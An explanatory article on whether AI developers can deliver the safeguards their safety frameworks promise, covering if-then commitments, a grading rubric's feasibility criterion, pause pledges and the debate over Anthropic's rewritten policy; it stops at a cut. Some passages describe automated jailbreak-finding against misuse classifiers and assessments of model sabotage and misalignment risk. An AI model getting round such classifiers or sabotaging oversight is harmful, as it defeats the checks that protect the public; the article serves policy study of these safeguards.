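# Whether AI Developers Can Deliver the Safeguards Their Safety Frameworks Promise

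## What safety frameworks promise and what the feasibility test asks

An AI safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. These policies mostly concern cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and help with chemical or biological weapons. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, count a risk as catastrophic if it could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, a threshold they concede is somewhat arbitrary. When they wrote, four companies had such a policy: Anthropic (since September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) and the start-up Magic (July 2024). Another 13 had promised at a summit in Seoul to produce one by February 2025.

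In a typical framework, the developer names the threats it worries about, describes the tests that would reveal a dangerous capability, lists the safeguards it will apply at each level of capability, and explains who inside the company makes sure this happens. Many of the safeguards are for models that do not exist yet, so a developer may well be promising something it has not built and does not fully know how to build.

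### If-then commitments

These policies rely mainly on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. The "if" half is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A summary of Anthropic's third version, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the example of biological skills that would help someone make a weapon.

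OpenAI applied a commitment of this type on September 1, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company concluded that its model Astra had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks on them, even in many well-defended systems, without a human directing each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the placement triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards.

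Deciding whether the "if" half has been met can take judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. In April 2026, after readers found the wording unclear, Anthropic (2026) specified that it meant progress in aggregate AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company told investors on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the system card (the test report that accompanies a model) for its newest release, Anthropic had put that model below the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But in that case the date a safeguard is due can depend on a forecast, which a developer that is behind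 on the safeguard has some room to dispute.

### What developers promise

Frameworks change often enough that it matters which version is in force. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it three times by the end of May. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2, from April 15, 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) added a separate document to match Californian and European rules but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In August, the company announced a rewrite because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had largely drafted in 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI appears to have kept version 2 as the published text while adding stricter practices.

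Promises about weight security concern the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. RAND, a research organization, grades weight protection from SL1, which is enough against amateurs, to SL5, which is enough against top-priority operations by the most capable states. Anthropic groups its required safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and has applied the third, ASL-3, to some models since May 2025. In October 2024, it published plans for ASL-3 that it described as non-binding. The plans included requiring several people to approve any temporary access to the weights and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

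Misuse safeguards are meant to stop users from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers train the model to refuse, run classifiers (separate models that scan requests and answers), monitor traffic and ban accounts. The hard test of these safeguards is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past them on most requests in a dangerous field. Under its current policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves one goal from February 2026, which was to build an in-house method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for finding them. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons and had a deadline of January 1, 2027.

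Developers also make promises about evaluations, the tests they use to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold and how much risk it carries. Anthropic's current policy commits the company to Risk Reports that quantify risk across all its deployed models. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps govern the company, has had the authority to request outside review of those reports.

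A pause commitment is a promise to hold back training or release until the required safeguards are in place. The wording of these commitments has changed considerably. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays policy advocate Nathan Calvin's objection that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Under the current text, Anthropic remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it, as the company clarified in April 2026. OpenAI has recently been firm in practice. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said in August 2026 that people could not proceed with their workloads until training runs met the new requirements, however long that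 took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). By November, OpenAI was also holding back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, until it met the company's safety standards, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

A framework can also include an escape clause that lets the developer lower its safeguards if competitors do not match them. A promise that looks unconditional then depends on what rivals do.

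### The grading rubric

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI published their rubric for grading safety frameworks in September 2024. They wanted governments, academics and civil society to do the grading, rather than the companies themselves. The rubric has three categories, seven criteria and 21 indicators. The indicators are the more concrete things that a rater (an outside person or body that grades frameworks or safety practice) can examine.

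| Category | Criterion | Question | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | If the company adhered to the framework, how likely is it that risks would stay acceptable? | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Does the framework account for uncertainties? | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
| Adherence | Feasibility | How difficult is it to meet the commitments? | Commitment difficulty; developer competence; resources committed |
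| Adherence | Compliance | How likely is the company to comply? | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Do the people who implement the framework have the power to do so? | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Expert review; implementation audits |

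Each criterion gets a grade from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). The grade depends on how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement it leaves, and whether the effort behind it is in proportion to the stakes. An A means any further improvement would be marginal. A C means the core is in place, but there are notable gaps and the effort falls just short of what the stakes warrant. An F means almost every part needs work. The criteria are not weighted.

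The three yardsticks should agree for most criteria, but they can conflict on feasibility. A developer that puts all its resources into a safeguard nobody knows how to build has made an effort commensurate with the stakes, yet it still cannot meet its commitment. The tier descriptions do not specify which grade it should get.

### Feasibility and its three indicators

In the rubric, feasibility is how difficult it is for a given developer to meet the commitments in its framework. Alaga and colleagues want raters to judge whether the proposed measures are realistic or too ambitious for the developer's present capabilities and constraints. They include this criterion because a developer may depend heavily on a promised safeguard to keep some risk down and then discover, perhaps after the dangerous model already exists, that it cannot put the safeguard in place.

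The first indicator, commitment difficulty, concerns the task, not the company. It covers three questions: whether the science and technology to meet the commitment exist yet, whether they will exist by the time the commitment falls due, and whether other actors have already done what the framework requires. The second question is the awkward one because it requires forecasting both when the safeguard will be ready and when a model will cross the threshold.

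Anthropic's jailbreak-finding goal is a rare case where a developer stated its own forecast. In February 2026 the company said it had "moderate confidence". It had a technical path in mind but called the goal a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict. Anthropic reports that it finished on October 6, almost three months early, with an automated system that it compared against bug bounties run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Anthropic made the comparison itself, which is a reason to discount the result a little. Still, the result is evidence that a rater who marked the goal down as speculative in February would have been too harsh.

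The second indicator, developer competence, covers whether the company has the knowledge, skills and experience in-house. A track record of similar work counts in its favor, as does training or hiring to build competence. Partnerships can make up for a gap. This is probably the easiest of the three indicators for an outsider to assess, since track records are partly public.

The third indicator, resources committed, covers time, funding and talent. Alaga and colleagues warn that an unrealistic deadline, too little money or people without the right skills can each cause a seemingly feasible commitment to fail. They add social and political capital for promises that involve unusual collaborations or favorable treatment by regulators. Recent figures give an idea of the scale. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring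 has a computing overhead of about 20%. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve weight security and alignment, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. The company had by then fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which likely reflects both its commitment and how much needed fixing.

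All three indicators require a rater to know what the promise is. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), ailabwatch complained that the sections on safeguards generally didn't state the level of assurance the company would reach, so the document was not much of a commitment. Such a vague promise would score well on feasibility only because it is easy to keep, and the rubric relies on other criteria, especially transparency, to identify such promises.

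### Cannot and will not

Adherence covers feasibility, compliance and empowerment, which all affect whether a developer keeps its promises. Feasibility is about what the developer is able to do. Compliance is about whether the company has made sure its staff will follow the commitments, by giving each task an owner, rewarding good conduct and checking the work. Empowerment is about whether those staff have the access and independence to act, for instance against a product team that wants to ship.

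Anthropic's first policy included a clear example of a commitment that the company was unable to meet. It called for evaluations with a sixfold scaling buffer, roughly an assurance that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in scale. In its review of the first year, Anthropic listed this among its shortfalls in one domain and explained that its techniques could not confidently make such predictions. It used empirical observations and rough predictions instead. Better incentives or a more powerful safety team would not have helped, at least not by the deadline.

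For a "will not", the nearest recent example lies outside any framework. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's offer of independent evaluators embedded in the company with employee-level access. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups and gave them access to some internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they do not meet the pledge. No missing technology stands between a company and a visitor's login. (The program is a pilot and may grow into what Altman described, so "has not" may turn out to be fairer than "will not".)

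Many cases are less clear than these two. In the same first-year review, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and said the delay let its teams do better work. Three months may have been too short, or the company may have preferred quality to punctuality. It responded by extending the interval to six months. The rubric also blurs the distinction between what a company can do and what it chooses to do, because "resources committed" measures what the company chooses to allocate. A rich developer that gives its safety team too few resources would score badly on feasibility even though it could keep every promise it made.

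### Four ways a promise can be out of reach

An unreachable safeguard is one that the developer cannot put in place by the date its framework would require it. Alaga and colleagues do not divide such safeguards into types. The four types below are this reference's own, and distinguishing them is useful mainly because their remedies differ.

The way a developer releases a model can rule out some safeguards. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The misuse safeguards that Anthropic planned in 2024 had four layers: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower and deeper monitoring, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. All four depend on requests passing through systems the developer controls, which doesn't happen when someone runs a downloaded copy on their own computer. More research funding would not change this, though the developer could make these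 safeguards feasible for its next model by not releasing the weights.

Other safeguards, such as the scaling buffer, are not yet possible for anyone. By OpenAI's own account, the same is true of a fully rigorous safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risk like those required in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes such cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Only research can make these safeguards possible, and nobody can promise when it will succeed.

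A safeguard can also be possible for some developers but not for the one that promised it. Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and can move a hundred people to safety work at once. A company with forty engineers can't do that, but it might hire more people, buy the service or find a partner, which would earn credit under the rubric.

Finally, a developer may need help from governments or competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a plan whose steps differ in how much outside help they need. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, could commit to embedded evaluators by itself, but governing the pace of AI requires democratic governments and industry to act together, and coordinating with China requires the United States government. OpenAI's leaders also want collective action, according to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και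 δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek outlet InfoCom. They propose shared standards under which companies prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set limit, so that more cautious firms do not lose ground. OpenAI points to its own pause in training, which put it at a competitive disadvantage and which it undertook without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. This type is the hardest to separate from unwillingness, because a company that could provide a safeguard alone but would rather not has an incentive to say that the safeguard needs everyone's participation.

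Some people think a rater should mark a framework down for promises the developer cannot keep, because a safeguard that is never delivered protects nobody. Others think requirements should depend on the size of the risk, whether or not anyone can meet them, and that a developer that cannot meet them should stop. A third group would describe what safety requires separately from what the company will actually do.

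## The case for marking down promises that cannot be kept

Holden Karnofsky helped invent the kind of policy this view criticizes. In 2023 he worked with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy and pitch it to companies. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted one, joined full-time in January 2025, and led the work on version 3 of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he argues that the unreachable safeguards in the old policy were already doing damage, although none of them was required yet.

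Karnofsky writes about how a company should set goals, but his reasoning can also apply to how outsiders grade them. If a promise that nobody can keep does harm as soon as a company publishes it, a rater has a reason to mark the framework down, even if the safeguard would work very well once it existed.

### Why an achievable goal gets more done

Karnofsky wants a public goal to act as a forcing function, something that pressures people to do what they would otherwise put off. He thinks a goal does this best when it is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. "Robustly beneficial" means that the work should still look worthwhile later, compared with whatever else the same people could have done.

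Karnofsky says the old policy's force came mostly from everyone at Anthropic knowing that leadership had publicly declared a goal, and little from the threat of a pause. Anyone who endangered the goal met friction and perhaps a complaint to someone senior, and missing it would be embarrassing. This plausibly works only while people believe the goal can be met, since few people are embarrassed by failing at something their colleagues think is impossible. Karnofsky compares this to running a 5K, which he finishes faster when he is trying to beat his own best time than when he is trying to beat the world record.

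He supports this by comparing three goals inside one company. Protection against jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons was hard but proved achievable, and he credits the policy with getting many busy departments to cooperate on it. The ASL-3 security standard had a mixed record, partly because staff disagreed about whether it covered sophisticated insiders. He judges that the goals for the higher tiers, ASL-4 and ASL-5, were not close to achievable, and that the policy failed as a forcing function for them.

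He attributes the failure to Anthropic setting the higher goals according to what would make the risk low, without asking whether anyone could meet them in time. Anthropic gives a similar account in its announcement, conceding that some of the stronger safeguards might prove "outright impossible" without collective action.

The comparison is suggestive, but the three goals also differed in other ways. ASL-3 was close, and Anthropic had defined it in detail but left ASL-4 largely undefined. A distant, vague goal might fail to motivate anyone even if it were achievable.

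### What preparing for ASL-4 was like

Karnofsky says people at Anthropic generally understood the higher tiers to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and perhaps preventing such attackers from jailbreaking the models. These requirements would apply once a model could, for instance, substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons program or dramatically accelerate AI progress. When he wrote in February 2026, the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching such capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be about the same.

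The urgency that had driven the company to reach ASL-3 disappeared. Staff had two options, neither of which was a plan for meeting the requirement on time. They could try long shots, which might produce very strong protection but would probably waste a lot of effort, or they could improve security gradually and hope that regulation or slower-than-expected AI progress would keep the requirement from applying soon.

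### Pressure on the risk assessment

The more serious harm he reports concerns the "if" half of the if-then commitment. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. He thought that would badly damage the company for little public benefit.

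This pressure matters because the evidence leaves room for judgment. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. When the evidence fits either answer and one answer could stop the company's main business, even honest people may well favor the answer that lets the business continue. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* relays the same worry as one of the company's justifications for rewriting its policy, and notes that such a bias could give outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

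Anthropic's conduct at lower thresholds fits this account fairly well. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold below the acceleration one, but admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the most pressing misalignment risks. It was able to write such a case, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risk despite finding that the threshold had not been crossed. It also applied the ASL-3 safeguards while still in doubt. So when Anthropic could deliver a safeguard, it responded to doubt with caution. Whether it would have judged differently if it could not deliver the safeguard is untested, because it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels.

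### Meeting the letter and doing the wrong work

Karnofsky also warns of "goodharting", in which people satisfy a measure but neglect what it was meant to track. Staff who must implement a safeguard they consider unreasonable may work hard to meet its letter while ignoring its purpose. He presents this mostly as a risk and gives no example of Anthropic's staff doing this over ASL-4.

Anthropic's drive toward ASL-3 security concentrated on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. He thinks those limits were a fairly good bet, but worries that focusing on them led Anthropic to neglect many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. The people who do this work are often the ones who care most about safety, so a badly chosen requirement takes time from them in particular.

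This harm supports the case less than the others do. Anthropic built the network limits, so they were feasible. If they were the wrong priority, they failed Karnofsky's third condition, robust benefit, which a feasibility grade does not measure.

### How far to trust the account

All of this comes from one insider describing his own project. Karnofsky led the rewrite and had been pushing for it since February 2025, so he had strong reason to remember the old policy's drawbacks vividly. A commenter on his post added that he has a large financial interest in Anthropic through marriage. In his favor, he is criticizing an approach he once promoted, and, as thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments.

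He says he does not think Anthropic actually made an unreasonable call about any model. When a critic asked what the pressure implied about the company's ability to govern itself, he answered that he had meant psychological pressure, not pressure from executives.

In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the critic argued that if fear of a pause distorts the assessment, removing the pause takes away one reason to bias the results, but the conflict between commercial success and safety remains and will probably grow. One could accept all of Karnofsky's account of distortion and conclude that someone outside the company should make the assessment. He answers that stricter commitments are not automatically safer. That may be right, but it does not show that easier promises would work better than outside assessment, and a company could adopt both.

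### Planning around a safeguard that will not exist

The rubric addresses the risk that developers will depend on a safeguard they cannot build, but a promise that cannot be kept can also mislead people who have no part in keeping it. Someone worried about the theft of model weights might drop another plan, such as lobbying for government help or opposing the model's development, because the developer has promised to protect the weights. When the safeguard fails to arrive, it may be too late to start on the other plan. In that case, the promise has left people worse off than if the developer had said nothing, even if the developer was sincere.

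In a comment on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalls telling people for years that no AI company could withstand state-backed hackers without drastic measures. When others argued that the United States had to build powerful AI before China, he would reply that China would steal the weights. They answered that Anthropic had committed to preventing that, so it must be possible. He believes that some leaders in the effective altruism movement and some AI safety researchers, including some at AI companies, would have chosen different strategies had they not believed this. He does not think the promise fooled many computer security specialists.

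Other participants disagreed about how common it was to rely on the promise. One critic wrote that people had made career decisions based on the pause commitment. Another commenter, who had discussed the merits of top-level weight security with funders and policy groups about a year earlier, had never heard anyone cite Anthropic's policy as a reason to pursue it. Karnofsky guessed that the claims of reliance were partly true, but said he had seen few specifics about who promised what, or who planned around it. The evidence of reliance therefore consists mainly of recollections, which are believable but don't show how much harm followed.

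If Habryka's account is accurate, people had reason to rely on the policy even though it always allowed for revision. He says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that they urged him to hold it to the thresholds. The revisions could also come late. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the security standard. Anyone who had counted on protection against such insiders had very little time to make other arrangements.

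The argument is more hypothetical for regulators. Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about which safety practices are feasible without slowing the industry much, and that they can more easily require what companies already do. A promise of strong future safeguards could persuade them that companies have the problem under control. He thinks the rewrite sends regulators two mostly true messages: companies do not plan to take the most demanding steps alone, and governments cannot leave safety up to them. He does not name any regulator who believed otherwise because of the old policy.

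### Whether the test rewards low ambition

If raters mark down difficult promises, companies will presumably stop making them, because a developer could earn an excellent feasibility grade by promising almost nothing. Thezvi complains in a second post that version 3 does roughly this, making almost no meaningful commitments about which models Anthropic may release.

Defenders of the test can answer that feasibility is only one criterion, and that a trivial promise should do badly on credibility. Karnofsky asks for ambition as well as achievability. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

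This answer works only if the rater keeps the grade for each criterion separate. Alaga and colleagues caution that a single overall score would lose important nuances. If a rater averages the grades, a company can replace a harder promise with an easier one without lowering its overall score.

Anthropic now has a short record that can help show how ambitious a company stays once it sets achievable goals. Its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the wording of five roadmap goals that the company set in February 2026 and has since completed or retired.

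| Goal | Stated confidence | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data to detect misuse | High | April 1, 2026 | Finished March 29 |
| Choose and begin one to three long-shot security projects | High | April 1, 2026 | Two under way by April 2 |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | None given | July 1, 2026 | Declared complete July 8 |
| Check training and behavior against the constitution, a document on how Claude should behave | Moderate to high, depending on the part | October 1, 2026 | Partly met, retired October 19 |
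| Find jailbreaks better than the bug bounty does | Moderate | January 1, 2027 | Finished October 6, 2026 |

The two goals with high confidence throughout were modest, since they asked Anthropic only to write a report and start some projects. The jailbreak goal was much harder. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the company's automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 pairings. It took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. This result suggests that a goal can be achievable without being easy.

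Anthropic's record on the constitution goal is less flattering. It had planned to attack its own alignment arguments thoroughly and admits that it did so less extensively than intended. It says it retired the goal to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will strive not to make goals less ambitious merely because it "simply can't execute". An outside reader can't really tell whether Anthropic retired this goal for the reason it gave or because it couldn't execute it.

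### When the unreachable comes within reach

A safeguard that nobody can build today may be possible by the time a model requires it. Karnofsky once defended ambitious commitments partly for this reason. He thought that some goals that seemed unreachable might turn out to be reachable, because the industry was moving fast and the arrival of powerful AI was uncertain. Even for goals that stayed out of reach, he thought it was useful to agree that they were desirable, start on them, and figure something out later. He did not foresee that people would come to see the commitments as hard unilateral promises that were very difficult to revise.

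Anthropic's work on isolated networks, which have no ordinary connection to the outside world, shows how quickly a judgment about feasibility can change. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that such networks were feasible within one to two years. In October, after building prototypes, it planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future. The two statements don't flatly contradict each other, because running finished models in isolation is probably easier than isolating a whole research operation, and the prototype work had not focused on the matching physical security. But a rater who had graded isolation as infeasible in May, based on Anthropic's statement, would have had to reconsider within six months.

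Those who favor marking down would draw a different lesson from the same project. Anthropic had promised a small prototype, a list of the components needed and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines, but not isolated networks by a certain date. By October it judged that it had broadly achieved these goals in substance. A developer can use goals of this kind to work toward a distant safeguard without promising to deliver it. A rater could then grade the feasibility of the next step and revise the grade as evidence came in.

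That reply does not cover every case. A distant target can attract money and researchers to a problem long before anyone can list the next steps, and a developer judged only on its next step gets no credit for this. Karnofsky partly accepts this point, since he still wants companies to publish ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, but he objects to presenting them as one company's plan.

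### Who knows what a developer can do

An outside rater sees much less than the developer does. Anthropic, for example, redacts parts of its public roadmap and gives the full version to its full-time employees, board and trustees. A developer can exploit this by claiming that a safeguard is impossible when it is only expensive, or by saying it is on track to deliver a safeguard that cannot be built.

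When Karnofsky first promoted these policies, he assumed that companies knew better than he did what was achievable and would push back on what was not. Anthropic seems not to have done so. Habryka says that when he doubted the company could secure itself against state attackers, employees dismissed his concerns and told him to defer to its security leadership, who they said considered the work on track. He was an outsider with, in his own words, an amateur background in computer security. Karnofsky now agrees that the company had no plausible path to such protection on the relevant timescale, short of a pause or something close to it. Habryka is recalling private conversations, and people tend to retell the predictions they got right. But his account suggests that inside knowledge doesn't guarantee a sound forecast, particularly when the forecast also helps a company recruit.

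A rater may not need inside knowledge to judge the most extreme promises. RAND had stated publicly that SL5 was not currently possible, which was enough reason to question any near-term promise to reach it. Promises in the middle range are harder to judge, and for those the rater depends on what the developer discloses. Defenders of the test can ask developers to state their confidence in each goal when they set it, as Anthropic did for most of the goals above, and then compare those statements with the results. Five goals from one company are too few to show whether its stated confidence is reliable, and the company also judged its own success.

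## The case for setting requirements by the risk and stopping when they cannot be met

A developer can keep an if-then commitment without building the safeguard. It has promised not to train, or not to release, a model with a certain capability until a certain protection is in place. If the protection isn't ready, the developer can leave the model untrained or unreleased, which doesn't require a research breakthrough.

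People who hold this view think requirements should follow from the risk, so they would not rate a framework lower because its requirements are hard to meet. If protecting model weights from a hostile state takes years, a framework that requires such protection accurately reflects how hard safety is to achieve, and an easier requirement would not reduce the danger. They would rate a framework lower only if the developer has not promised to stop when it cannot meet the requirements, or if that promise is not credible.

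### What a promise to stop adds

Raters who apply the feasibility test have to guess whether a safeguard will exist by the time it falls due, which nobody can do reliably. If a developer was too optimistic, a commitment to pause means that it loses time instead of going ahead with weaker protection and leaving other people to bear part of the risk.

The threat of a pause also gives developers a reason to work on safety. Anthropic argued in 2023 that its policy would encourage this work because solving the safety problem would let the company resume training more capable models. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's effect came from something other than this threat, but he concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews are a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training.

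According to thezvi, many people who feared that AI could kill everyone treated these policies as a compromise in which companies could keep developing AI for now because they had agreed to stop if they could not meet the conditions later. If a company then drops its commitment to pause, those people have tolerated the development and received nothing in return.

The developer has to stop at the right stage, though. Withholding a finished model keeps customers from misusing it, but a thief can still steal the weights, so a promise about weight security may require a pause in training. Anthropic's first policy covered both stages, committing the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The developer also has to notice when a model has reached the threshold, and its tests may miss a dangerous capability.

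### Putting a number on failure

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a review of five frameworks by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, gives the fullest statement of this approach. They wrote it for a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, but the views are their own. The review covers Anthropic's policy of March 2025 and OpenAI's of December 2023, both since replaced, and those that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published by February 2025 (xAI's was a draft).

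Collman and colleagues want a developer to estimate the chance of each of three failures: not anticipating a dangerous capability, not detecting one, and not being able to provide adequate mitigation. The developer should then estimate the risk that remains after every available mitigation, and halt if the total risk exceeds the expected benefits. They found no provision in the five frameworks for putting probabilities on any of this.

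The feasibility test measures something close to the chance that a developer cannot provide adequate mitigation. A rater who applies the test gives a low grade when the chance of success is low, whereas Collman and colleagues want the developer to publish the chance of failure and count it toward a decision to stop.

Suppose a developer estimates a 50% chance that one of its models will cross a threshold within two years, and a 90% chance that the required safeguard will not be ready by then. If the two events are independent, the developer has a 45% chance of having to stop. Employees, investors and regulators who saw that figure would understand what the company had promised, and the company would have a reason to keep money in reserve. The two events are probably linked, since faster AI progress brings the threshold closer and leaves less time to prepare, although AI might also speed up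 work on the safeguard.

The reviewers point to NASA, which often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels of risk that would make it consider halting. The comparison is somewhat generous to the idea, because NASA can draw on long experience with similar hardware, while an AI developer would mostly be guessing. Collman and colleagues accept this but think even a guess is useful, since other people can dispute it. A harder problem, which they also raise, is that a company that expects an honest figure to scare off investors has a strong incentive to produce a comforting one.

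They do not expect engineers at AI companies to devise adequate mitigations against a misaligned superintelligence, so they think honest risk management would probably lead to a pause. A reader who is much more hopeful about the safeguards could still want developers to publish the estimate.

### When a promise to stop is hollow

Of the five developers, Anthropic had made one of the clearer promises. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards and the company could not implement them, it would pause development until it could. But Collman and colleagues noticed that Anthropic had removed an earlier promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in training or a long delay before release. None of the other four had made a similar promise.

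The omission matters because a company can make a pause much harder to carry out without changing the wording of its pause commitment. If it borrows heavily against the revenue from its next model, for example, it may not be able to afford to hold that model back. A rater would then have good reason to doubt the commitment.

The reviewers judged OpenAI's 2023 commitment "effectively toothless". OpenAI had said it would continue to develop only models it rated "high" risk or below after mitigation. It made an exception for "safety-enhancing" development of models above that level, and it could resume other work once it had reasonably assured itself that doing so was safe. Collman and colleagues point out that OpenAI had described training on human feedback as its main method of aligning AI. Such training is also an ordinary way to make a model more useful, so the exception could cover much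 normal development.

Version 2 of Anthropic's safety framework had an escape clause, which thezvi quotes. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then add little to the danger. It would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the United States government to regulate. The promise was conditional but still meaningful, because Anthropic could use the clause only in response to another developer and would have had to admit the risk publicly. Thezvi objects that under version 3 Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first, even where the risk it adds is not small.

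### A promise its maker can rewrite

A commitment to pause has to stay in force until pausing requires a major sacrifice. Anthropic's did not last that long, and much of the criticism of version 3 of its safety framework is about whether the promise to pause was ever a commitment.

In 2023, someone complained online that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were very clear and called the complaint lazy. According to thezvi, Hubinger thought there was a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. Oliver Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

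After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only described the text and had made no claim about whether Anthropic would change it. In the discussion below *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Habryka compared this to a website operator who, when a user asks whether the site might share private messages, points indignantly to a privacy policy that forbids it. A week later, the operator changes the policy and shares the messages. Habryka thinks a company has not committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time.

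I find it hard to see how most readers in 2023 could have taken Hubinger's answer as a remark about wording alone.

Drake Thomas, who also works at Anthropic, thinks critics have taken that exchange out of context. But he agrees that the company and many of its employees, himself included, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they proved to be, and he calls this poor judgment.

The commenter aysja argued in the same discussion that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust particular safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then structure, which many saw as the main point of the policy. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected large changes, because other projects of his had ended up bearing almost no resemblance to the original pitch. He also rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, since this revision took about a year of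 hard work.

A slow revision process still offers some protection, but mainly to people inside the company, who can follow the drafts and object. Thezvi thinks the real enforcement mechanism was that people would be angry if Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky, by contrast, wants people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that a looser commitment is a worse one. If they did, a company would face less backlash for breaking a commitment, so the commitment would constrain it less.

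Not all the critics think Anthropic should have kept the promise. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks dropping it was right, although he wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause. But if it stopped because of the policy, he says, it would look as if it had made itself uncompetitive with a foolish promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back. According to thezvi, almost nobody argues that Anthropic should pause purely because it once said it would. The case for stopping therefore has to rest mostly on the risk.

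### What happens if rivals continue

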